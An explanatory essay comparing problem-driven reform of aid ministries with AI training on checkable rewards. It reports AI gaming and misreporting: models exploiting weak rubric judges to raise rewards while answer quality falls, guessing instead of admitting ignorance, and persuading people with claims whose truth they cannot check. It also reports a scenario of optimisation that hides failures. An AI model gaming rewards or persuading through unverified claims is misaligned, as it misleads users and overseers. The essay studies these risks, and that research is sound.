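Coefficient Giving can wait ten years to learn whether a grant worked, but an official who buys textbooks for a ministry has to order again next year and needs to know sooner whether a new way of ordering works. Problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) is a reform method for such officials. Local teams define a problem, try small steps, review the results quickly and adjust. Matt Andrews of Harvard, Lant Pritchett, and Michael Woolcock of the World Bank designed it. Pritchett has complained that trials drew attention away from growth and capable states, and PDIA is his answer to how a state becomes capable.

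### Reforms that change only the appearance

Donors have been good at building schools, roads and clinics, and much worse at helping ministries run them. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, describe an African country where one of them had to review the design of a large education project, the sixth in a row. Over twenty years, the previous five had all aimed to both build schools and make the ministry more capable. The schools were built, but the ministry still couldn't carry out the project.

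They blame what they call isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of successful ones without learning to do what they do. In their example, international organisations made a law requiring competitive bidding for public purchases one of their first demands after the wars in Liberia and Afghanistan. A donor can check from abroad that a government has passed the law, opened an agency and published the rules. The government gets credit and money for these things, whether or not it then buys better goods for less.

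CABRI, a network of African finance ministries, describes similar cases in *Building PFM Capabilities* (PFM stands for public financial management). Governments introduce new payment systems but still pay wages late, or pass laws to control spending but keep committing money they don't have.

In a capability trap, governments keep adopting reforms like these to keep money and approval coming in, but never get better at their work. People inside government have little reason to change this, because a minister advances by signing up to the reform and nobody consults the clerk who knows why the textbooks are late. The law is a proxy for honest purchasing, so the measure has replaced the goal.

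Andrews and his co-authors are too quick to call it obviously false that countries stay poor because of bad leaders. A minister who profits from a favoured supplier has good reason to welcome a law that nobody will enforce.

### A reform in Sri Lanka

In August 2016 Sri Lanka's government wanted foreign investors to start new export industries. The country had exported much the same few products for over two decades. Donors had given the Board of Investment one list of promising industries and the Export Development Board another, but hadn't taught officials how to make such lists. The officials asked a Harvard team for the best method. The team said there wasn't one and offered to help them develop their own through PDIA. *Learning to Target for Economic Diversification* (Andrews, Ariyasinghe et al., 2017) describes the next few months.

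Officials from several departments of the Board of Investment, with two from the Export Development Board, met in September to define the problem, including why it mattered and to whom. They agreed that the country was failing to identify products and services that could attract foreign investment and raise exports, and was losing jobs and foreign currency as a result.

They then broke the problem into causes on a fishbone diagram, with the problem at the head and the causes along the bones. The causes included a lack of agreed target industries, overlapping old laws, and inconsistent policies on land, tax and labour.

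The team scored each cause from 1 to 10 on its importance and on how much the team could do about it soon. It considered every cause important, but thought it could do little about the inconsistent policies and old laws. It picked five others, including the missing targets, the shortage of industrial land and poor coordination between agencies, and then narrowed its work to three.

The team planned backwards to find a small first step. Its two-month goal was a working method for choosing industries, which meant picking a method and getting access to data within two weeks. So its first task was to ask the World Bank and Harvard how they chose industries, and to search online.

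Two weeks later the team told a Harvard facilitator what it had done, what it had learned and what it would do next. Both organisations had shared their methods, but other agencies had not been helpful with data. The members also struggled to find a day when they could all meet, because they still had all their ordinary work to do. About a month in, they got a simple World Bank sheet for scoring industries on whether they would have a large impact, had a good market, were ones in which Sri Lanka could compete, were likely to attract investors, and faced obstacles that were fairly easy to remove. The bank had been suggesting target industries to the government for some time, but nobody had asked how it chose them. The team turned the sheet into a template and tried it on some practice industries.

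The team widened its support by getting the Board of Investment's director general to approve the work and by keeping the chairman informed. It also spread what worked, eventually assessing 30 industries, and the results went into the board's corporate plan and the country's export strategy, according to Tillekeratne's *Re-visiting the “Sector Targeting” study*.

PDIA is supposed to start from problems rather than missing solutions. In the 2012 paper's example, an official complains that her country scores a D for purchasing because it has no law on competitive bidding. Asked repeatedly why that matters, she concludes that the real problem is overpriced and shoddy goods harming public services. By that standard, "we have no agreed target industries" sounds more like a missing solution. The team arrived at it because it was a cause they could tackle.

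Scoring causes by how soon a team can act on them therefore steers teams toward causes that are easy to change, even when others matter more. The facilitators argue that small steps teach officials something and win them allies, who make harder steps possible later. This is plausible, but someone would have to follow teams for years to see whether they return to the hard causes.

### What the team watches instead of a target

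The 2012 paper describes a hypothetical government whose textbooks cost 30 per cent more than its neighbours' and have arrived a month late two years in a row. A team could pick a few districts and spend one month recording when the books arrive. The people collecting the dates would report each day on which sources were reliable, and could change their questions immediately. The team would then have an up-to-date figure for the delay and be responsible for reducing it.

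That figure is an outcome metric. PDIA changes who chooses the metric, how often they look at it and what they do next. Donors usually monitor whether money has been paid out and staff have followed the plan, then evaluate what the project achieved at the end. A PDIA team reviews its own problem every few weeks and can drop whatever isn't working.

The method also needs a measure to get started. Andrews and his co-authors cite research on health reformers in Burkina Faso, who paid little attention to unequal access to care, partly because they had no shared way of measuring it. Some believed earlier reforms had solved the problem.

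Foreign investment in Sri Lanka was not going to rise within five weeks, so the facilitators judged a team's progress by whether it was learning new things and working with new people, on the theory that solutions to complicated problems emerge that way. At monthly workshops, teams presented their work and voted for the one that had made the most progress, which won a small prize. Learning and new contacts are proxies too, and a team could have plenty of both without attracting investment.

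The value of quick feedback depends on how soon the results appear. Suppose a ministry tries one small change a month for two years. One in five of the changes would really help, and a month's figures give the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. Of the 24 changes, the ministry keeps about

4.8 × 0.7 ≈ 3.4 that help and 19.2 × 0.3 ≈ 5.8 that don't

More than half of the changes kept through quick local feedback are useless. But useless changes may be cheap, and testing each kept change for another month would leave about 2.4 that help and 1.7 that don't. A trial might take the same two years to test one change conclusively, and that change would have only a one in five chance of helping.

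If the monthly figures were right only half the time, the ministry would learn nothing from them. For late textbooks, they are probably right about 70 per cent of the time or more. For the decisions of foreign investors, or what children will remember in five years, a month's figures may be little better than chance. Andrews and his co-authors recommend PDIA only for work that depends on the judgement of many officials and has no known method. They say ordinary donor projects nearly always succeed when the task is to deliver something known to work, such as vaccines.

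### Evidence, mostly from insiders

Most of the evidence for PDIA comes from case studies by people who designed or ran the programmes. Harvard facilitators wrote most of the Sri Lankan account, although the officials reviewed it and are named as co-authors. Three of PDIA's promoters wrote the Mozambique study, *Opening Adaptation Windows onto Public Financial Management Reform Gaps in Mozambique* (Andrews, McNaught and Samji, 2018).

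Neluni Tillekeratne, who worked for the Harvard project, went back to the Board of Investment in 2018 and interviewed three officials, who listed eight effects of the study. The most concrete concerned land. Officials had assessed over 80 plots and found 25 that could become industrial zones, and the government had chosen three to develop, the first in more than 15 years. Another team had spent months courting makers of solar panels, a new industry for the country. It found that an investor needed approvals from 36 agencies, up to 12 from each, and the government set up a committee to coordinate them. One of the world's largest manufacturers had responded. Tillekeratne counts this as an investment secured, but also writes that negotiations were still under way.

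National figures can't show whether any of this worked. Foreign investment passed $1.6 billion in 2018, according to Daily FT's *From ports to power*, but the Easter bombings of 2019 and the pandemic followed. Newsfirst's *Sri Lanka's $5B FDI Target Under Pressure* (2025) covers a report in which investors still complained about slow decisions and cancelled projects. The report also found that the Board of Investment struggled to act as a single point of contact because authority was split across government. The team had identified poor coordination as one of its five causes nine years earlier.

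CABRI has used PDIA more than most. Teams from seven African countries finished its programme in 2017, after six months of work on problems they had chosen. CABRI's *Getting things done* says that all seven achieved real results, among them faster budgets, better financial reporting and fewer unpaid bills. If each problem had been as likely to get worse as better on its own, seven improvements out of seven would happen by luck once in 128 tries. But officials tend to choose a problem when it is at its worst, and bad spells often pass. If four in five such problems would have eased anyway, the chance of seven out of seven is

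0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

*Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea* (2023) studied public finance reform in six African countries, using interviews, observation and a short survey. It found that PDIA gets results in the short term, and described testing of the method as still in its infancy. Interviews and observation can show how teams worked, but not what their ministries would have achieved without PDIA.

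The results from Burundi are easier to check. *Escaping the capability trap* (Campos, Randrianarivelo and Winning, 2013) presents Leadership for Results, a World Bank programme there, as PDIA in practice. By the bank's account, the programme cut the delivery time for textbooks to about 60 days and raised HIV screening in 100-day cycles. Delivery times and screenings are easy to count and can change within months, but the evidence comes from the organisation that ran the programme.

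The larger studies provide only indirect evidence about PDIA. Honig found that tight control from headquarters did more harm in unpredictable countries. An analysis of 6,000 World Bank projects, cited in the 2012 paper, found that project outcomes depended a good deal on the quality of the project manager. Both suggest that the judgement of people close to the work is valuable, but neither tested whether fortnightly reviews improve that judgement.

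### What donors adopted, and what lasted

The idea spread quickly among donors. In 2014 a workshop at Harvard led to the Doing Development Differently manifesto, whose signatories wanted reformers to work on problems that local people cared about, make small bets and drop the ones that failed. That year DFID replaced much of its rulebook with Smart Rules, which gave the official in charge of a programme more freedom to change it midway. USAID promoted a similar approach called "collaborating, learning and adapting", and wrote it into its planning rules in 2016. It also drew up a learning agenda, a list of questions it needed to answer to work better.

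These changes are usually called adaptive management, which means planning a programme so that staff can revise it as they learn. They had to fit within agencies' existing controls. DFID kept its results framework and payment by results, and USAID officers still had to follow earmarks and purchasing rules. A contractor who has promised to train 500 judges can't easily change course in month four if training turns out to be the wrong approach.

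PDIA also faced obstacles in recipient countries. Accountability Initiative, an Indian research group, thinks PDIA would require changes to how India makes policy, because junior officials have too little say in decisions and their incentives don't suit trial and error. In Sri Lanka, officials struggled to find time to meet even with their superiors' approval.

The Trump administration closed USAID as an independent agency in 2025, leaving the learning agenda without the agency it was meant to improve. The British foreign ministry had already replaced the Smart Rules after absorbing DFID. A later UK government report on evaluation mentions tests of new monitoring approaches and new research methods for hard-to-measure problems, so some of the interest survived the merger.

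PDIA has lasted better in organisations that don't belong to a single donor government. CABRI calls its PDIA programme its flagship. CABRI's *Building Public Finance Capabilities Programme (BPFC) 2024* (2024) reports that teams from Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Kenya and Mauritius presented their progress in September 2024, before the cuts. Guinea's team was working on the government's unpaid bills. The World Bank was still using short problem-solving cycles in Burundi in March 2026, according to its *Leadership as a lever to strengthen project outcomes in Burundi* (2026). This time its team had concluded that technical fixes alone wouldn't speed up projects, because project leaders had trouble delegating and handling disagreements.

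### Did trialists use PDIA without knowing it?

In 2018, Pritchett began giving a talk claiming that the debate over randomized trials was over and that he had won. Ogden (2020), in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*, agrees that many of the criticisms were right, but argues that researchers who run trials corrected their faults through the same process that Pritchett recommends.

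Trialists began with local problems, as PDIA requires. Kremer's friend had to choose seven schools. Santiago Levy ran a trial of Progresa because he feared the next Mexican government would cancel it. The economist Pascaline Dupas was living in Kenya when she saw a friend struggle to buy malaria medicine for her baby. She helped found a charity that gave away bed nets, and when critics said people wouldn't value free nets, she ran a trial that varied the price.

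The trialists then experimented with the method, moving from small trials of textbooks to trials of reforms that covered millions of people. Doctoral students learned by managing other people's trials for a year or two, and shared those lessons at conferences. J-PAL and similar organizations gave the method a broad base of support.

Ogden gives evidence that trial practice improved. Trialists helped set up a public registry where researchers record their plans in advance, and J-PAL began offering a service that tries to reproduce a paper's results from scratch. He cites Eva Vivalt's finding that trials exaggerated the significance of their results less than studies using other methods did, and that this exaggeration declined over time. More trials now test both whether a programme works and why.

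But Ogden concedes that trialists mainly solved their own problems, such as getting published and advancing their careers. Practitioners of PDIA ask whose problem they are solving, and satisfying a referee is seldom a poor household's problem. He also quotes a finding that fewer than 5 per cent of J-PAL's evaluations had led to policy on a larger scale. The feedback was also slow. A doctoral student's apprenticeship lasts longer than a PDIA programme, and the coding error in the Kenyan deworming study stayed in print for over ten years. Ogden's description would fit almost any profession that learns from its mistakes, so it is weak evidence that PDIA works. He was also chairman of GiveWell, which relies on trials.

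His comparison is more useful for showing how close the two camps can be. A trialist who starts from a foreign result, runs another small experiment at home and adjusts is doing much the same as a PDIA team. They differ in speed and in what they accept as feedback.

### Holding such a team to account

An outsider may find it hard to tell a good PDIA reform from a bad one. Andrews and his co-authors suggest that the government with the late textbooks might keep its single supplier, because the country has no other, but speed up the contracts and get communities to inspect the supplier's work. They admit that such a solution will always be difficult to "sell" to outsiders. An auditor would see a contract that had gone to the same firm for years without competition, which could also be a sign of corruption. The team's own account of what it learned wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart.

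Local control also raises the question of which local people have it. According to the 2012 paper, reformers must bring in the powerful politicians who protect existing suppliers, since they can block any change. But these politicians could also steer the team towards a problem that doesn't affect the suppliers. In Sri Lanka the team answered to the heads of its own agencies, and the workers who were supposed to get the new jobs had no part in it.

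This objection is much weaker when progress on the problem can be measured with a number. Andrews and his co-authors consider Cash on Delivery aid closely related to PDIA. In that scheme, a donor pays for an agreed result and leaves the method to the country, so PDIA's supporters accept outside measurement of outcomes. They object to outsiders measuring whether officials followed the plan.

Payment can tempt governments to inflate their figures, as Gavi found. A donor could avoid this by attaching no money to the team's fortnightly figures and paying for an occasional independent survey instead. The survey would work for late wages and unpaid bills, but much less well for fair courts, where the donor would have to rely on expert reviewers. The Gates Foundation did something like this for CABRI's programme when it commissioned an outside review, *Interim Evaluation of the CABRI Building PFM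 Capabilities programme* (Lawson, Hegarty and colleagues, 2020).

A funder could also test the method with a lottery. PDIA's designers contrast their experiments with randomized trials because a trial usually fixes the programme in advance. But a trial could fix only the method (the training and regular reviews) and let each team find its own solution. Suppose eight ministries apply each year and four win a place by lot, giving 20 in each group after five years. If the problem eased in 16 of the 20 ministries without PDIA and 19 of the 20 with it, chance could easily explain the difference, so researchers would need to measure how far each problem had shrunk. Each ministry could choose which figure to track, as long as an outsider recorded it before the draw.

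## Does training on checkable rewards pull AI towards checkable tasks?

An AI model can write 24 answers to a maths problem in seconds, and a computer with the answer key can mark them all, while a ministry that tries one change a month needs two years to get 24 results. Developers rely heavily on this kind of automatic marking in training, and some researchers expect it to leave AI systems excellent at work a computer can mark and much weaker at everything else.

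### From a marked answer to a better model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes a word or part of a word at a time. It picks each one partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which gives them a base model. They can then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which they score its answers and use the scores to adjust the model.

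A verifiable reward is a score that comes from an automatic check. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list the usual checks. A computer can run a program against unit tests, which are short tests of whether code does what it should, compare a maths answer with the known solution, or look up whether a cited source supports a claim. One round of training goes like this:

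1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a maths problem.
2. The model writes several answers.
3. A program checks each answer and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes likelier to write the answers that passed and less likely to write the others.

If two answers out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each answer counts by its distance from that average:

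pass: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and fail: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The software then rescales these numbers and uses them to set how strongly to reinforce or discourage each answer. If all eight answers fail, every distance is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". By his account, a task is easy to train on when:

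- everyone agrees what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- it is easy to rank solutions, as well as to pass or fail them

A sudoku meets these conditions, since it takes a while to solve and moments to check. An essay doesn't, because checking every claim in it can take longer than writing it. A new diet is even further from meeting them, because anyone can propose one, but finding out whether it makes people healthier would take years.

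Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, resulting in a "jagged edge of intelligence". Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar claim (quoted in Willison, 2025), but he focuses on how far an AI can practise a task. To practise, the AI must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each.

Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. But he says a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The tasks most likely to contradict the law are therefore mostly missing from his evidence.

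Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, for example by writing an answer key for a maths contest or a good set of tests for a program. The law may therefore reflect where developers have already done this work as much as it reflects the tasks themselves.

### Maths problems and research questions

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

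The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, and the update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 had been faulty, and models had received no credit for any faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58 per cent, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise. The scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from verifiable rewards and how much from bigger models or more computing time per problem.

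The best evidence on research without an answer key comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent, an AI model that can run programs and work for days unsupervised. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model time and rented processors. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

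The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question on this, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

One agent had to design a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built on. It tested six approaches on artificial changes to the data and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper concluding that no such detector could exist, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had flagged many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

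This fits verifier's law quite well. A program crashes or runs, so engineering gives constant feedback, but nobody can grade a decision to abandon an idea after two hours. Training on such decisions would also be very slow. If each paper took two working days to review, one expert would need about 90 years to grade 10,000 attempts.

An AI reviewer could do the marking instead, if it could tell good research from bad. The AI reviewers in the study were right to reject the drafts nearly every time. But both drafts were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers could recognize good research or would reject almost anything.

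The study covers two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. The team repeated one experiment with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. A third model later scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath, so the contrast between maths and research is partly a contrast between models.

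### Some of the gains shrink

Progress on checkable tasks may also look larger than it is, because those are the tasks on which people publish scores. Tu and colleagues retested seven openly available models trained with verifiable rewards, using the same settings for each and averaging 32 separate attempts. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, an American school maths contest.

| Model | Reported score | Score on retest | Change |
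|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | −15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | −7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 | −6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 | −2.5 |
| AceReason-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| DAPO-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | +1.6 |

Six of the seven scores fell, but only three fell by more than 5 points. Chance and settings alone can move a score on this contest by 3 to 5 points. Some scores on other contests went up.

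A larger problem arises when developers compare a trained model with its base model but allow the trained one more attempts. Imagine a base model that solves a certain kind of problem 10 per cent of the time, and a trained version that solves it 30 per cent of the time. With one attempt each, training has tripled the success rate. With 32 attempts, the base model finds the answer at least once with probability

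1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97

and the trained model almost always does. A developer who gave the trained model 32 attempts and the base model one would report a jump from 10 to nearly 100 per cent.

The example also illustrates a dispute about what the training does. Sceptics think it mostly sharpens a model, making it more likely to give answers it could already give. Others report that long, carefully designed training lets a model find solutions that repeated sampling from the base model doesn't. Tu and colleagues think the evidence supports the claim that training can broaden a model's abilities under the right conditions. If the sceptics are right, developers should expect the fastest progress on problems that base models sometimes solve, whether or not those problems matter most.

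Some models had probably also seen the test questions. When Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80 per cent of each problem's text, three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, still correctly answered 58 to 60 per cent of an older set of problems. On a 2025 contest, they correctly answered 0 to 3 per cent.

Tu and colleagues still consider verifiable rewards effective. They think only that developers should treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until those claims have passed such controls. They tested mostly small models with public weights, so their results provide little evidence about a system like GPT-6 Astra.

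### Winning arguments without an answer key

AI models are very good at persuasion, even though it has no correct answers to check against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

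| Human persuaders | Their average shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and the AI raised about 15p more per person than canvassers from a firm that had collected for that charity.

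Hackenburg and colleagues instructed existing models from several companies to supply information, and didn't train any of them to persuade. A computer also can't score persuasion in seconds, because each result takes a person's time. Verifier's law concerns how easily developers can train for a task, but these models seem to have picked up persuasion from other training, perhaps from the huge amount of argument in the text they learned from.

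Much of the AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well.

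The number of accurate claims predicted shifts in opinion less well, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. Developers can measure these shifts and could train a model on them, but the training would reward a false claim about as much as a true one. The effect also faded. After 5 to 10 months, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans was no longer detectable. An opinion rating taken straight after a chat is therefore a poor proxy for a lasting change of mind.

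### Does skill spread from one kind of task to another?

The persuasion results show that AI can excel at a task nobody can mark automatically, but not whether training on checkable tasks helps or hurts on other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) addresses this by varying the training questions separately from the source of the reward. The questions ranged from maths to open-ended chat. The reward came either from an automatic check or from a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

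Training on chat questions with a reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths with an automatic check. But answers to open-ended questions improved most from training on open-ended questions with a reward model. When training used an automatic check, they soon stopped improving, whatever the training questions were.

If this holds for the largest models, a developer who trains only on checkable tasks will get an AI skewed towards them, but could largely avoid this by also training on open-ended work. But the experiments used small models that answered in one go without extended reasoning, and the open-ended answers were scored by AI judges, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

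Training can also weaken behaviour that the check doesn't reward. With a pass-or-fail check, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. Admitting ignorance is therefore the neglected task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. On a factual quiz that Tu and colleagues used, a medium-sized Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a comparable model trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, the first model's accuracy was 12.5 per cent and the second's was 10 per cent.

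The reward isn't the only possible cause, since a third model, trained to imitate written reasoning without any reward, left only 102 blank. In a much larger pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the trained one left fewer blanks and was more accurate, at 34.6 per cent against 27.5. A developer could reduce guessing by giving some credit for a well-judged refusal to answer.

AI's abilities were uneven before verifiable rewards became common, so those rewards can't have started the pattern, though they may have made it more pronounced. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

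### Marking by checklist

Developers want models that write well and give sound medical advice, but automatic checks can't grade either skill. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), training without such a check tends to produce the fluent but poor text that people call "AI slop". A common response is the rubric reward, in which a judge, usually another AI model, scores an answer against a written checklist.

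Each criterion on the checklist has a weight, and some criteria describe faults to avoid:

reward = (weight of good points included + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

A hypothetical rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for naming the danger signs, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning dehydration. An answer that covers only the first two scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Adding a sentence on dehydration raises the score to 1, even if dehydration is irrelevant to the patient. Adding a false statement doesn't lower the score, because no criterion penalizes it.

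*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model trains on such scores. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted, and Goodhart's law would predict it. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small model on medical and science questions. One AI judge supplied the reward. A panel of three of the most capable models marked the same answers separately, and their marks did not affect the training.

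They distinguished two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the judge misapplies the rubric. They ran the training with a weak, cheap judge and with a stronger one. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medical | 83% | 92% |
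| New credits the whole panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medical (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science (7-point scale) | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's marks had levelled off. A developer looking only at the reward would have seen no reason to stop training. About a third of the mistaken credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion.

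The last two rows concern the other failure, in which the rubric leaves out something important. Judges from the panel preferred the model trained under the strong judge to the original on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

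Mahmoud and colleagues think the likely cause of this is what rubrics contain. In the ones they examined, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something and only 8.6 per cent was for getting facts right or leaving things out. Listing the points a good answer should make is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. They haven't tested this explanation by changing the weights.

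The finding is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and used only AI judges. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts usually agree with one another, but AI judges may share blind spots. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several AI judges whether summaries were faithful to the original articles, and their verdicts correlated with human ratings at only 0.42 to 0.50. Two of the judges agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, more often than the human raters did, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

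Researchers are trying several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the checklist at each step so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. Another option is to penalise a known bad habit, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can encourage a different one. When they penalised long answers, the answers got shorter but also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the penalty had worked. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a swap.

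*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that a program can check and uses AI judges to score the rest. This leaves less room for reward hacking. It could also recreate the pull towards checkable qualities within the rubric, if developers come to favour criteria that a program can check over those that need a judge.

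## What does the aid episode predict about AI, and where does the comparison fail?

A developer who favours rubric criteria that a program can check is making much the same choice as an aid agency that counts the judges it has trained. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expected AI to make this bias towards the measurable much worse. In his example, anyone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which work. But trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody would learn the answer soon enough to adjust.

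Christiano argued that institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and that machine learning would strengthen this bias because it can search through vastly more strategies. In his account, police forces would first use it to reduce reported crime, and would eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People would keep getting richer for a while, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. He presented this as a story about the future, without data, and said that none of his concerns was new.

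Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn a similar worry into an economic model. They compare what it costs AI to do a task with what it costs a person to check the result:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to check. If AI can do 60 of 100 tasks more cheaply and people can afford to check 45, the gap is 15 percentage points. The number of AI's tasks that people can't afford to check could be larger than 15. If only 30 of the 60 are among the 45, people can't afford to check the other 30.

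Nobody has measured either share. The history of aid suggests five narrower predictions, and there is already some evidence on each.

### Investment will flow to checkable tasks

GiveWell's early search for proven charities produced a short list of mostly health programmes. Similarly, developers and investors who want quick proof that AI works will probably put most of their money into tasks like programming.

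Catalini and colleagues say that the first widely adopted AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can check the output in seconds. That fits measurability bias, but they don't give spending figures by task. Code is also attractive because there is an enormous amount of it to train on and the people who build AI are programmers themselves. Weather forecasts can be checked the next day, and Fairless complains in *Before the next pilot graveyard* that new development programmes fund forecasting and other narrow applications, such as clinical decision support, that don't address how AI will transform poor countries' economies.

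A good test would compare AI spending on each kind of work with the wages employers pay for it. If management and teaching attracted as much investment per dollar of wages as programming does, the prediction that AI investment favors easily measured work would be wrong. If programming attracted more, that would support the prediction without proving bias, because programming might simply offer better returns, as bed nets might in aid.

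### Developers will restate hard goals as checkable ones

DFID wanted to improve children's nutrition but counted a child as "reached" after one deworming tablet. The nearest AI example is a rubric for medical answers. After training, a model's answers improved when judges scored them with the rubric and got worse when judges scored them without it.

The same pressure exists outside the laboratories. The Center for Global Development says that most designers of AI-powered social services will need help to establish metrics. Suppose a health ministry offers a chatbot to pregnant women. The ministry wants safer births, but a team that rewrites the messages every week can't wait nine months for each result. The team will probably count replies instead. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* warns that good model performance is not enough to make a programme succeed.

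Restating a goal in measurable terms can be harmless, as with counting the number of people on HIV treatment. The prediction that developers will turn to checklists would be wrong if they mostly kept training models for hard tasks on experts' overall judgements, without a checklist. Using a checklist would be harmless if experts who had never seen it kept preferring the model's answers as the model's score on it rose.

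### Measured output will outrun final value

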